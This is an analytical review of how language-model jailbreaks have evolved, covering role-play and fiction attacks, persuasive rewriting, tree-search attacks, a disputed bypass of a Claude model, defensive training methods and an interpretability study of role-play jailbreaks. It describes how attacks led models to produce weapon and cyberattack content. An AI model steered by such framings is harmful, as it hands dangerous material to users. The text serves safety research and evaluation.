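In January 2025, a jailbreak called "Time Bandit" used a period of history as its setting. CERT/CC's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes how questions about a chosen era could lead the model to give forbidden content. CERT/CC is a coordination centre, sponsored by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, that publishes notes on software vulnerabilities and has no product to promote. Christopher Cullen, who wrote the note, included a reply in which OpenAI thanked Dave Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and promised to keep working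 on robustness. The reply doesn't measure how often the method worked.

Kuszmar also reported "Inception", in which the user sets up one fictional scenario and then a second one inside it. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) lists eight affected services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, and says nearly identical wording worked on all of them. This suggests the weakness was not limited to one company's training.

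In the version of the note dated 29 April, DeepSeek was the only company with a published statement. It called the method a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in the system's architecture, and the note lists it as "not affected" even though DeepSeek is also on the list of affected services. The status of six other companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, was "unknown". CERT/CC states that various vendors had altered their services to prevent the jailbreak but does not name them. It rated the jailbreaks on their own as low in severity.

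Four days after GPT-5's release on 7 August 2025, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that NeuralTrust, an AI security company, had used a story told over several messages to get step-by-step instructions for a petrol bomb from the model. NeuralTrust combined a survival story with a technique that gradually steers the conversation, and no single message openly asked for the instructions. The company has a commercial reason to publicise such failures, and one successful conversation doesn't show how many others failed. But the example does show that a story could lead the newest model of the time to produce content it would normally refuse.

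### Release-day claims and why they give no success rate

Some jailbreakers publish their results on social media as soon as a new model comes out. The best known, who uses the name Pliny the Liberator, announced a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 shortly after Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026. Europa Press' *Vulneran la seguridad de Claude Fable 5 en menos de 48 horas* (2026) reported that the jailbreak took less than 48 hours and produced manuals for cyberattacks and chemical processes. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) also treated the bypass as fact.

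Anthropic said the posted examples don't prove a real jailbreak of its core safeguards, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass*. It also hadn't confirmed that a text Pliny published was the model's internal instructions. Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* attributes the dispute partly to disagreement between developers and researchers about what counts as a jailbreak. Neither side had fully disclosed the technical details, so outsiders couldn't settle the matter.

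If the posted replies are genuine, the product gave those answers at least once, which is enough to refute a claim that nobody can get past the safeguards. The answers may still have been inaccurate or harmless, and the same method might not work on another request. The posts are also weak evidence about fiction, because Pliny attributed the bypass to prompting with several AI agents rather than to a story or character.

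Nobody can calculate a success rate from Pliny's screenshots either, because jailbreakers seldom publish their failures. Five screenshots could come from six attempts or six hundred. Pliny also chose the requests and decided which answers counted as successes, whereas *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) used a fixed set of requests and a panel of judges.

0DIN tested more systematically, running its catalogue of known jailbreaks against each new model. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 130 of these jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The last test was incomplete because Anthropic disabled Fable 5 on 12 June, citing a US export-control directive. Hall says Pliny's post caused the directive but offers little evidence beyond the timing.

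Hall gives no total for the catalogue, so these counts can't be turned into success rates either. The catalogue covers jailbreaks of many kinds, and 0DIN sells a scanner that uses such tests. Even so, a fall from 130 to 91 between two models released six weeks apart is probably a real improvement against known attacks. The implications for new attacks are less clear, because 0DIN rewards researchers for disclosing their methods responsibly, which may give developers a chance to train against the same prompts that 0DIN later uses as a test.

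## Three readings of the trend

There are three main explanations for why DAN has become less effective while new stories and characters still sometimes work. The generalization reading is that safety training now teaches models to judge the request itself, whatever character or story surrounds it. The patching reading is that training has taught models to recognize prompts developers have already seen, and attackers have moved on to new ones. The investment reading is that resistance improves where a developer decides to work on it, often by adding filters outside the model, and stays weak elsewhere. Researchers don't use these names, and many would probably accept parts of more than one reading.

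### The generalization reading

The case for the generalization reading is that developers have changed what safety training teaches. Early safety training mostly showed a model examples of good and bad answers and left it to infer the rules, so the model might learn that certain wording calls for a refusal without learning why. The best-documented changes come from OpenAI, which has an interest in presenting them favourably but has published how most of them work.

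One change is to train the model to reason about a written safety policy before it answers. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how the company did this for its o-series models. The developers first trained a model to be helpful, with no safety data. They then gave it prompts together with the relevant part of the policy and collected its reasoning and answers. They removed the policy from the prompts and trained the model on these examples, so that it learned to recall the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for better answers, and had a second model score the answers against the policy.

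OpenAI's main example is a request in ROT13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places. o1 decoded the request, identified it in its reasoning as an attempt to trick the model, and refused. In principle, a model could handle a story the same way, by working out what the finished scene would contain and checking that against the policy. OpenAI reported that o1 gave fewer harmful answers than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. But the jailbreak prompts in that comparison came from a public benchmark, so the results can't show how o1 would handle an unpublished story.

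Reasoning doesn't guarantee a refusal, either. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) describes research on poorly aligned reasoning models. Many of them identified harmful prompts and leaned towards refusing for most of their reasoning, but lost that tendency just before answering.

Another change is to rank instructions by who gave them. In *The Instruction Hierarchy*, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024) argued that models are vulnerable partly because they often give a developer's instructions no more weight than text from an untrusted user. They trained models to ignore the lower-ranked instruction when two conflict, and reported large gains in robustness, even against types of attack that weren't in the training data. Alter-ego prompts are an obvious target for this method because they try to overrule the developer.

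OpenAI now ranks system messages highest, followed by messages from developers, users and outside tools. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, express the rule as a shrinking set of acceptable replies. B₀ is the set of all possible replies, and Cᵢ is the set that satisfies the instructions at rank i, counting down from the top:

Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ if any replies remain; otherwise Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁

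Suppose the system message forbids the model from revealing a PIN, and a user asks for a story in which a character reads the PIN aloud. The model can't follow both instructions, so it should ignore the user's.

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on this rule with adversarial examples, which are prompts written to make the model fail. An attacking model with no safety guardrails wrote a message that conflicted with a higher-ranked instruction, tried it on the current version of GPT-5-Mini, and revised it based on the result. The researchers then used the final version in training. As GPT-5-Mini improved, the attacks had to become harder.

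The tasks were mundane, such as keeping a PIN secret or avoiding a banned word, so that a short program could check the replies. Guo and colleagues left out requests for harmful content because they are harder to grade reliably. Yet when they put a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour on OpenAI's safety tests fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. This is good evidence for the generalization reading, because what the model learned from PINs and banned words apparently carried over to harmful requests.

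The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models on the original kinds of task, with bonuses for success and the chance to revise after each reply. The attackers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the retrained version, even though they made more attempts per task against the retrained version (an average of 52, compared with 33). The gains can therefore persist under adaptive attacks by people, but these attackers were trying to elicit PINs and banned words rather than dangerous instructions. When Guo and colleagues trained an attacking model against the retrained version, the attacker's success rate rose steadily.

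OpenAI has also changed how it rewards answers. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, illustrate the weakness of the old method with two questions to o3 about igniting fireworks material electrically. Both asked for the same details, but one read like a technical exercise and the other sounded slightly more suspicious. o3 answered the technical-sounding version in full and refused the other. Their alternative scores the reply instead of the user's apparent intent:

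reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores run from 0 to 1. A reply that seriously breaks the safety policy gets 0 for safety, so its reward is 0 however helpful it is. A completely safe reply with a helpfulness score of 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6, which encourages the model to offer general information or a safer alternative instead of a flat refusal. The method suits fiction well because a model can write the scene and leave out the working instructions.

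OpenAI used this training in GPT-5. Yuan and colleagues compared GPT-5 Thinking with o3 on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users. GPT-5 Thinking's share of safe answers was 9 percentage points higher on requests with an unclear purpose and 10 points higher on malicious ones. The two models differ in many other ways, so the researchers also trained a pair that differed only in the type of safety training. In that pair, the new method improved safety on unclear requests and left it about the same on malicious ones. Fictional requests are closer to the unclear kind, but the prompts were a sample of ordinary use rather than a collection of jailbreaks.

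OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) of GPT-6 Astra credits new robustness training for the model's greater resistance to jailbreaks but doesn't describe the techniques.

If the generalization reading is right, newly written frames should fail more often with each generation, because a new plot doesn't change the content the model judges. The reading would be wrong if new stories of similar quality kept succeeding at the same rate across generations. A fair test needs stories that are new to every model and a way to rule out the effect of outside filters.

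### The patching reading

Wei and colleagues supplied the theory behind this reading in 2023, before OpenAI had published any of these methods. They proposed two causes of jailbreaks, competing objectives and mismatched generalization. Both arise from how developers train models, so blocking a particular prompt leaves the cause in place.

*Jailbroken: How Does LLM Safety Training Fail?* argues that making models larger wouldn't solve the problem of jailbreaks. Even in its safety stage, the training method on which GPT-4 was based rewards the model for staying close to its pretrained version, so safety still competes with the tendency to continue text plausibly. Larger models also gain abilities that their safety training may not cover. GPT-3.5 Turbo couldn't follow instructions in Base64, which protected it from harmful requests in that form. GPT-4 could follow them, and it sometimes complied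 with the harmful ones. Fiction may pose a similar risk, since a more capable model can follow a more intricate plot.

Wei and colleagues gave the use of ROT13 as an example of an ability that GPT-4 lacked and GPT-5 might gain. OpenAI's example of o1 refusing a request uses the same cipher, so in at least one case a model gained the safeguard along with the ability. A single example chosen by the developer is weak evidence that the gap between abilities and safeguards has closed, but it fits Wei and colleagues' recommendation to make safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect.

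Wei and colleagues' test of Claude v1.3 is an early example of what the patching reading describes. Anthropic had apparently trained this model to refuse harmful role-play. They sent it and GPT-4 the same 32 harmful requests, using four popular role-play prompts from Jailbreak Chat and a range of other attacks. The table gives the share of requests each model answered.

| Attack | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
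|---|---|---|
| AIM, a role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Developer mode, version 2 | 53% | 0% |
| Developer mode with a rant | 50% | 9% |
| Evil confidant | 0% | 0% |
| Combination of encoding and other techniques, without role-play | 94% | 81% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

The text of Wei and colleagues' paper gives 0% for all the role-play attacks on Claude, but its results list 9% for one of them. Claude also refused a harmless request inside these prompts, so it was apparently reacting to the role-play rather than the request. GPT-3.5 did the same after its November 2023 update. The training worked against familiar role-play but gave little protection against other attacks. Wei and colleagues didn't try unfamiliar stories, so it is unclear whether Claude had learned to resist role-play in general or only the popular prompts.

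Later researchers have treated the theory as plausible but unproven. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) calls the two causes a prominent hypothesis and notes the specific reasons for failures remain poorly understood. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* reports support for mismatched generalization from attacks that combine techniques a model can resist individually.

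FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, makes the argument about patching most directly. For *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) assembled 67 jailbreak components, including narrative and role-play frames, mostly from public sources. They rewrote most of them because they expected providers to have patched exact prompts that circulate widely. "What transfers is the underlying mechanism," they write, once an attacker builds something new around it. The components can be combined in more than 100 million ways, far too many for a developer to patch individually. Their remark about patching is a reason for the test design, not a finding. They found no universal jailbreaks for two of the four models in their main comparison, so the mechanisms didn't transfer everywhere.

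Models may also rely on surface features when they rank instructions. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, summarised research by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell on how models distinguish their own reasoning from a user's text. The models relied heavily on style, so text that imitated their reasoning could sometimes override their training. When the researchers changed the style of that text but kept its meaning, the attacks' average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. The attacks didn't use fiction, but they expose a weakness in ranking instructions, which only works if the model can tell who wrote each one.

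The patching reading predicts that old templates will almost never work and that new frames will keep working in each generation. It would be wrong if the success rate of new frames fell close to that of old templates. The failure of DAN doesn't distinguish the patching reading from the generalization reading, because both predict it. OpenAI also checks new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which should keep many old prompts from working whether or not the models have learned anything more general.

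### The investment reading

In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK AI Security Institute, Davies argued that targeted work by companies, including separate classifiers and extra training for robustness, has improved resistance to jailbreaks much more than general gains in capability have. In a contest that the institute ran with the company Grey Swan AI, models with higher scores on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions, tended to resist attacks only slightly better. Some researchers had expected a stronger effect, with smarter models seeing through jailbreaks without much special training. The institute's testers also found that resistance varied widely between companies, and between biological misuse and other harms on the same model.

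Developers choose where to put this work. OpenAI strengthened the classifiers outside the model for GPT-5.6, then invested further in the model's own refusals for Astra. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards in the month before it launched Fable 5. Neither company is likely to put as much effort into stopping a model from writing an insulting story.

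If the investment reading is right, jailbreak success rates should differ between companies and types of harm in ways that release dates don't explain. An older model from a company that had worked hard to prevent help with biological weapons could resist stories on that subject better than a competitor's newer model, yet still help with fraud in the same fictional setting. The reading would be wrong if jailbreaks succeeded about equally often on models of similar age, regardless of the company or type of harm.

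### The June 2026 dispute over Fable 5

In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over how much resistance to jailbreaks a developer can provide. On 12 June, the government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably check nationality in real time, so it cut off all customers, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that night. According to PBS, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had told White House officials that researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic also traced the order to a report by Amazon researchers, which makes Hall's suggestion that Pliny's post was the cause unlikely.

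The researchers' method used no character or story. Anthropic showed the report to Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, who said she wasn't being paid. In accounts that Willison quotes, she said Fable 5 refused to review insecure code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the output into scripts for testing the fixes. Moussouris argued that nobody could remove this ability without making the model worse at repairing software.

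Axios wrote that one way to end the dispute was to make sure nobody could jailbreak Anthropic's models. It described this as an option, not a formal demand, and added that perfect resistance may be impossible. Anthropic had already written in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that it suspected no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance. It also warned that withdrawing models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this argument, but Davies, who spoke for a government institute, also thought developers were "a long way from cracking it" against dedicated attackers.

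The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier. Anthropic says the classifier blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. Fable 5's resistance to this technique therefore changed in under three weeks without a new model version. That supports the investment reading. It is also an example of patching, because the classifier targeted one reported technique.

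The two sides also disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same software flaws, so the method gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere. In a later post, Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to describe a jailbreak's severity. It had proposed judging each jailbreak by how much it adds to existing tools, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it.

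A model's unsafe answers can become less harmful as well as less frequent, but a success rate captures little of the change in harm. Yuan and colleagues rated the unsafe answers that o3 and GPT-5 Thinking gave to questions related to biological weapons, and found that 42.7% of o3's were moderately or highly harmful, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's.

### Which readings are compatible

The generalization and patching readings differ on what happens when someone tries a new story on a newer model. Both could be partly right, if training carries over to some unfamiliar stories but not others. The success rate of new stories would then fall with each generation but stay well above DAN's.

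The investment reading is compatible with either of the other two because it concerns why resistance improves rather than what the model learns. A developer can put effort into training that carries over to new attacks, blocking known prompts, or outside filters. The reading rules out the idea that models become robust simply by becoming more capable. OpenAI's methods don't depend on that idea, since each required training designed to improve resistance.

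Different readings could also be right about different harms. A company might train a model broadly against helping with biological weapons but only patch the best-known fraud prompts. An average across harms would then hide both patterns. To tell the readings apart, a tester would have to test the same unpublished stories on several generations of models from several companies, with the outside filters on and off, and report the results for each harm separately.

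## Do newer models resist new stories, or only prompts they have seen?

Two studies from 2026 partly answer this question. One tested the same Claude models with old templates and newly written prompts. The other examined the internals of open models to see what changes when role-play gets past their safety training. Neither is an ideal test, because the Claude study mixes role-play with other techniques and the open models are far smaller than the leading models.

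### Old templates and fresh prompts on three Claude models

Franco heads the AI security lab at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence in Turin. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* uses 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories, including fraud, cybersecurity, misinformation and child safety. Franco used the six fixed templates (one of them a DAN-style role-play), the single persuasive rewrite and the adaptive search described earlier. The table lists the adaptive search as tree search to distinguish it from iterative refinement, which keeps revising a single prompt after each refusal. An attack again counted as a success if four of the five judges voted for it, and the table gives success rates in per cent.

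| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | 0.17 | 0.04 | not tested |
| Persuasive rewriting | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Iterative refinement (some requests only) | 7.7 | 4.7 | not tested |
| Tree search | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |

The judges confirmed 235 successes among the 7,826 persuasive rewrites sent to Opus 4.8, a rate of 3.00%. The figures for iterative refinement are only a rough guide because they cover a different part of the request set for each model. A software fault stopped the Fable 5 run midway.

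The rows count attempts differently. Each request went through all six fixed templates, which counts as six attempts, while a whole tree search of up to three rounds counts as one. This exaggerates the gap between old templates and fresh prompts. If the 80 template successes on Opus 4.8 all came from different requests, the templates succeeded on 80 of 7,826 requests, or 1.0%. Even then, a single persuasive rewrite succeeded about three times as often as all six templates together. On Fable 5, the same calculation gives at most 0.2% for the templates, against 0.42% for the rewrite.

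Most of the adaptive attacks that succeeded did so within the first one or two rounds, so fresh wording seems to matter more than repeated corrections.

### How much of this is role-play

Franco doesn't report role-play separately, but the fixed-template counts give an upper bound for the DAN-style prompt. Even if that prompt accounted for every template success, it would have worked in only 1.0% of its attempts on Opus 4.8 and 0.2% on Fable 5. The true rates are probably lower, so this old role-play hardly works on either model.

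The persuasive rewrites mix role-play with hypotheticals and appeals to authority, so role-play could account for most of the 235 successes on Opus 4.8 or for almost none. In the few successful replies that Franco quotes, the model accepts professional or protective pretexts, such as security training or advice for parents, and none is obviously a story. But Franco chose those examples for the seriousness of the harm, so they are weak evidence of how common role-play was among the successes. *Jailbreak Mimicry* tested fictional and similar frames on their own, but not on any of these models.

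Franco's figures are therefore good evidence that one old role-play template fails and that some newly written reframings succeed. They can't show how often a new story would succeed, and they don't include a baseline of plain requests.

### Why the newest model did worst

Attacks succeeded most often on Fable 5.1, the newest of the three models. Across persuasive rewriting and tree search, 5.76% of attempts succeeded on Opus 4.8, 2.72% on Fable 5 and 8.19% on Fable 5.1. Most of the increase between the two Fable versions came from persuasive rewriting, which succeeded 33 times on Fable 5 and 597 times on Fable 5.1.

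The direction of the change depended on the type of harm. Under tree search, the success rate for child-safety requests fell from 10.2% on Fable 5 to 5.5% on Fable 5.1, while the rate for crime and economic harm rose from 2.9% to 11.3%. Franco concludes that nobody should assume safety test results for one version hold for the next.

A different attacker may explain part of the rise. Franco attacked Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 with a 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, an open model, with its refusals removed. By the time Fable 5.1 came out, Franco had switched to a newer 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, also without refusals. If the newer attacker writes more convincing prompts, Fable 5.1 would look weaker than Fable 5 even if the two were equally robust.

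Franco gives three reasons to think the difference between the attackers can't explain all the results. The two attackers are similar in size and come from the same family. Child-safety attacks became less successful, which a stronger attacker shouldn't cause. A stronger attacker should also have helped about equally with every kind of attack, but persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 and tree search only 1.7 times as often.

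The last of these is less convincing than it looks. Persuasion relies on a single rewrite, which depends entirely on how well the attacker writes, while a tree search can discard bad attempts. A better attacker could therefore plausibly help persuasion more. The child-safety result isn't decisive either, because Anthropic may have improved the model in that area by more than the new attacker gained. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle this, but Franco hasn't done so. Franco considers the direction of the change reliable but its size uncertain.

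Anthropic's own tests support the direction of that result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, gave undesirable responses to harmful requests in a single message "somewhat more often than recent Claude models". In longer conversations it did about as well as Mythos 5. It also accepted claims of authorization that it couldn't verify more readily than Opus 5 did, which is the sort of weakness a persuasive prompt would exploit. However, "somewhat more often" is far less than 18 times, and Anthropic didn't test the same prompts.

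Anthropic also found that the model handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on the claude.ai website. Franco's tests left such instructions out, so Fable 5.1 may do better on the website than these rates suggest.

### How far the judges disagreed

The order of the three models depends partly on how many judges have to agree that an attack succeeded. Fable 5 had the lowest attack success rate however many votes Franco required. Opus 4.8's rate was slightly higher than Fable 5.1's when Franco required one vote (10.39% against 9.91%) or two. With three or more, Fable 5.1's rate was higher, and the gap grew with the number of votes. When all five judges had to agree, Fable 5.1's rate was 4.11%, three times that of Opus 4.8.

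Fable 5.1's harmful replies therefore seem to have been more clear-cut. When at least one judge counted an attempt as harmful, all five did so about 41% of the time for Fable 5.1, compared with 13% for Opus 4.8. A looser threshold adds many more borderline replies from Opus 4.8 than from Fable 5.1. The attacker could again explain part of this difference, since a better-written prompt may draw a more complete answer.

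The strictest judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, confirmed 20.0% of the replies it reviewed, and the most lenient, GPT-6 Astra Pro, confirmed 66.5%. A unanimous verdict therefore depends mostly on Gemini.

An earlier version of the study counted a reply as a success if two of three judges agreed. One judge confirmed 99% to 100% of the replies, so a success almost always needed only one more vote. The tree-search rate for Opus 4.8 was 11.51% under that panel and 8.52% under the new one. The rates for both Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 changed, but Fable 5 had the lower rate under both panels.

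All the rates probably underestimate what the attacks achieved, because the panel saw only replies that an automatic scorer had already flagged. The scorer was the same model in every campaign except the tree search on Fable 5.1, where the attacking model scored its own attempts.

### Refusing more often is different from resisting better

A low attack success rate can mean that a model sees through disguises, or simply that it answers fewer prompts. Fable 5 gave a non-empty reply to only 56.1% of the persuasive and tree-search attempts. Opus 4.8 replied to 91.0% and Fable 5.1 to 76.4%. An empty reply can't contain anything harmful, so Franco recalculated the rates without them:

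success rate among replies = (confirmed successes ÷ attempts with a non-empty reply) × 100%

Tree search succeeded 393 times on Fable 5, which is 5.02% of all 7,826 attempts but 9.74% of the roughly 4,030 that received a reply. The table compares the two percentages.

| Attack and measure | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search, all attempts | 8.52 | 5.02 | 8.75 |
| Tree search, replies only | 10.13 | 9.74 | 12.07 |
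| Persuasive rewriting, all attempts | 3.00 | 0.42 | 7.63 |
| Persuasive rewriting, replies only | 3.07 | 0.69 | 9.50 |

Under tree search, Fable 5's advantage over Opus 4.8 almost disappears. Under persuasion, most of it remains. Franco infers that Fable 5 did well against tree search largely because it declined to engage, but that the three models differ in how well they resist a single persuasive prompt. (In discussing the change of attacker, Franco describes the remaining tree-search gap between the two Fable versions as "exactly zero". The study's own table gives 9.74% and 12.07%.)

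It is unclear whether the model itself declined to engage. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a refusal that the model writes arrives as ordinary text, so Franco's calculation would count it as a reply. Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 also have safety classifiers that can decline a request, and the reply is empty if they do so before the model has written anything, according to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*. A filter outside the model therefore probably caused many of the empty replies. Technical faults could have caused others, and Franco doesn't separate the causes.

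The cybersecurity results fit this explanation. Tree search succeeded on 11.4% of cybersecurity requests with Opus 4.8, but on only 0.6% with Fable 5 and 1.1% with Fable 5.1. Anthropic gave Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers a wider safety margin than those of earlier models, so they block a request unless it looks very clearly safe.

Leaving out the empty replies doesn't show how good the safety training is either, because a filter doesn't block prompts at random. Suppose a model would answer 10 of 100 disguised requests and refuse the other 90 in words, and its developer then adds a filter that blocks 50 of them. If the model would have refused all 50 anyway, the 10 successes now come from 50 replies, and the success rate among replies doubles to 20%. If the 50 include all 10 that would have worked, the rate falls to zero, even though the model is the same in both cases. Fable 5's 9.74%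 could therefore overstate or understate how often the model would comply without the filter.

Franco sent only harmful requests, so the refusal rates also don't measure how often the models wrongly refuse harmless fiction. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards wrongly block fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5's did at launch. This may be one reason Fable 5.1 replied more often, and some of its extra failures could be a side effect of a change that most users would welcome.

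### What role-play changes inside open models

Franco could see only the models' replies. With an open model, researchers can also examine the numbers it computes while reading a prompt. Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) did this in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* to find out whether role-play keeps the model from recognizing a harmful request or from acting on that recognition.

The researchers used four open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 14B. They took harmful requests from two public collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and wrote a harmless counterpart to each with the same topic, grammatical form and type of output. They then placed both versions in four role-play frames that each cast the model as an expert preparing a professional document. In the terms used earlier, these roles are assigned human characters rather than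 alter egos or stories.

Without the role-play frames, the models refused between 41.0% and 99.4% of the harmful requests, depending on the model and collection. With them, average refusal fell to between 0% and 10.4%. Part of this drop may be due to the system message, because every model except Gemma received a short standard one with the plain prompts but not with the role-play prompts.

In a further test, Chowdhury and colleagues kept the system message constant and split each frame into a persona, a scenario, and closing instructions about the task and its rules. On average, Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 gave harmful help on 13.9% of plain requests. No single part raised that average above 26.4%, but all three together raised it to 80.2%. Because the parts reinforced one another, a defence that recognised only the persona, for example, might miss much of what made the prompt work.

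### The harm is still visible to the model

The researchers compared how each model internally represented harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. A model represents each token it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these lists over the harmful requests and over the harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The difference captures how the model distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They measured it over the words of the request and again just before the model began its answer.

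They then calculated how much of the distinction was left under role-play:

remaining distinction = (r · p) ÷ (p · p)

p is the harmful-minus-harmless difference for plain requests, r is the same difference under role-play, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results. A score of 1 means the distinction is as strong as it was without role-play, in the same direction, and 0 means none of it remains in that direction.

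On AdvBench, when role-play turned a refusal into an answer, the score in the models' later layers fell from between 0.75 and 0.80 at the request to between 0.09 and 0.14 just before the answer. When the model kept refusing despite the role-play, the score before the answer was higher, at 0.26 to 0.30. HarmBench showed the same pattern with somewhat higher scores. These ranges leave out Qwen3 because it never refused under role-play, so there were no refusals to compare.

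The models evidently still distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones when they read them, but much less of that distinction remained where they started to answer. Chowdhury and colleagues call the link between these two points the "safety relay" and say that role-play weakens it. They credit earlier researchers with discovering that a model can represent harmfulness separately from refusal, and they add a breakdown of how the parts of a role-play prompt affect that separation.

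### Testing for cause

To test whether the weaker signal before the answer causes the failure or only accompanies it, Chowdhury and colleagues altered the models' internal numbers just before the answer, without changing the prompt. When they restored the missing difference for role-play prompts, refusals returned, reaching 100% in the best cases. When they removed that difference for plain harmful requests, the models stopped refusing up to 96.8% of them. Both results are exploratory because the researchers derived the changes from the same requests they tested them on.

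They ran stricter tests on requests that they hadn't used to design the changes. They shifted each model's numbers towards their values without the scenario or without the closing instructions. With no persona in the prompt, this reduced harmful compliance in all four models, by 11 to 72 percentage points. With a persona, the effects were less consistent.

In Llama, the researchers traced much of the scenario's effect to three attention heads, small components that combine information from different parts of a text. Replacing these heads' output with what they would have produced without the scenario cut harmful compliance by 56.2 points. Doing the same to random groups of heads had no comparable effect.

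These results show that what happens just before the answer influences whether the model refuses. They don't prove that role-play works through the measured loss of distinction, because changing the numbers at that point could affect other things too, as Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge. The held-out requests weren't all new, since 230 of the 258 had appeared in the team's earlier analyses. An AI model judged the replies in these stricter tests, and people didn't check a representative sample of its judgments.

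Cancelling the scenario's effect also made the models refuse more harmless requests, raising those refusals by 33.5 points in Llama and 87.4 points in Gemma. Gemma seems to have started refusing almost everything instead of regaining its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The difference between refusing more and resisting better therefore matters as much for changes inside a model as for filters outside it.

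### Small open models and frontier models

The four models are poor stand-ins for the ones Franco tested because they are small, date from 2024 and 2025, and in some cases had weak defences to begin with. Gemma refused only about half of the plain AdvBench requests. The role-play frames, which stay the same across requests, reduced refusal almost to nothing, whereas the DAN-style template in Franco's study succeeded at most 1% of the time on Opus 4.8. The frames and measures differ, but a gap that wide probably also reflects much stronger defences in Opus 4.8.

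Size seems to matter even within one family. Chowdhury and colleagues tried one of the four frames on Llama 3.1 70B, which has almost nine times as many parameters as the 8B version. The larger model still refused 64.8% of the AdvBench requests, while the smaller one refused 8.5%. When the larger model complied, however, the distinction had faded before the answer in the same way.

The pattern also held for new prompts, so the weakness is not limited to the four hand-written frames. The researchers had a program generate three role-play prompts for each of 50 requests. At least one of the three got harmful help for 46% to 62% of the requests, depending on the model. With the successful prompts, the distinction was strong at the request and weak before the answer.

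Letting Qwen3 reason before answering made little difference. Under role-play, it gave harmful help on 91.1% of AdvBench requests with its reasoning mode on and 97.4% with it off, and the rate on HarmBench hardly changed. This is weak evidence about OpenAI's deliberative alignment, which involves specific safety training as well as reasoning.

### What this means for generalization and patching

The results for Opus 4.8 roughly fit the idea that newer models resist only prompts they have seen, since old templates almost never worked and new prompts sometimes did. Fable 5 fits less well, because a single persuasive rewrite succeeded on only 0.42% of requests, not far above the templates' maximum of 0.2%. Tree search still succeeded on 5% of requests to Fable 5, though, and persuasion worked far more often on Fable 5.1. If Fable 5 had become resistant to persuasive prompts in general, either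 Fable 5.1 lost much of that resistance or a better attacker overcame it.

The high failure rate of new prompts supports the view that newer models also resist stories they haven't seen. The attacking model wrote each rewrite for the study, so Anthropic can't have trained on those exact texts, yet 97% of them failed on Opus 4.8 and 92% on Fable 5.1. The Claude models must therefore be reacting to more than familiar wording. In 2023, by comparison, a simple paraphrase was enough to make some of the prompts that OpenAI had blocked work again.

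Even so, the models may not have been judging the request itself. Researchers had published the persuasion strategies by 2024, so Anthropic could have trained its models against them without seeing these prompts. Many of the rewrites may also have been too poor to fool any model. Franco could have checked this by sending the same prompts to a model from 2023. If they had succeeded often on the old model and rarely on the new ones, the case for generalization would be much stronger.

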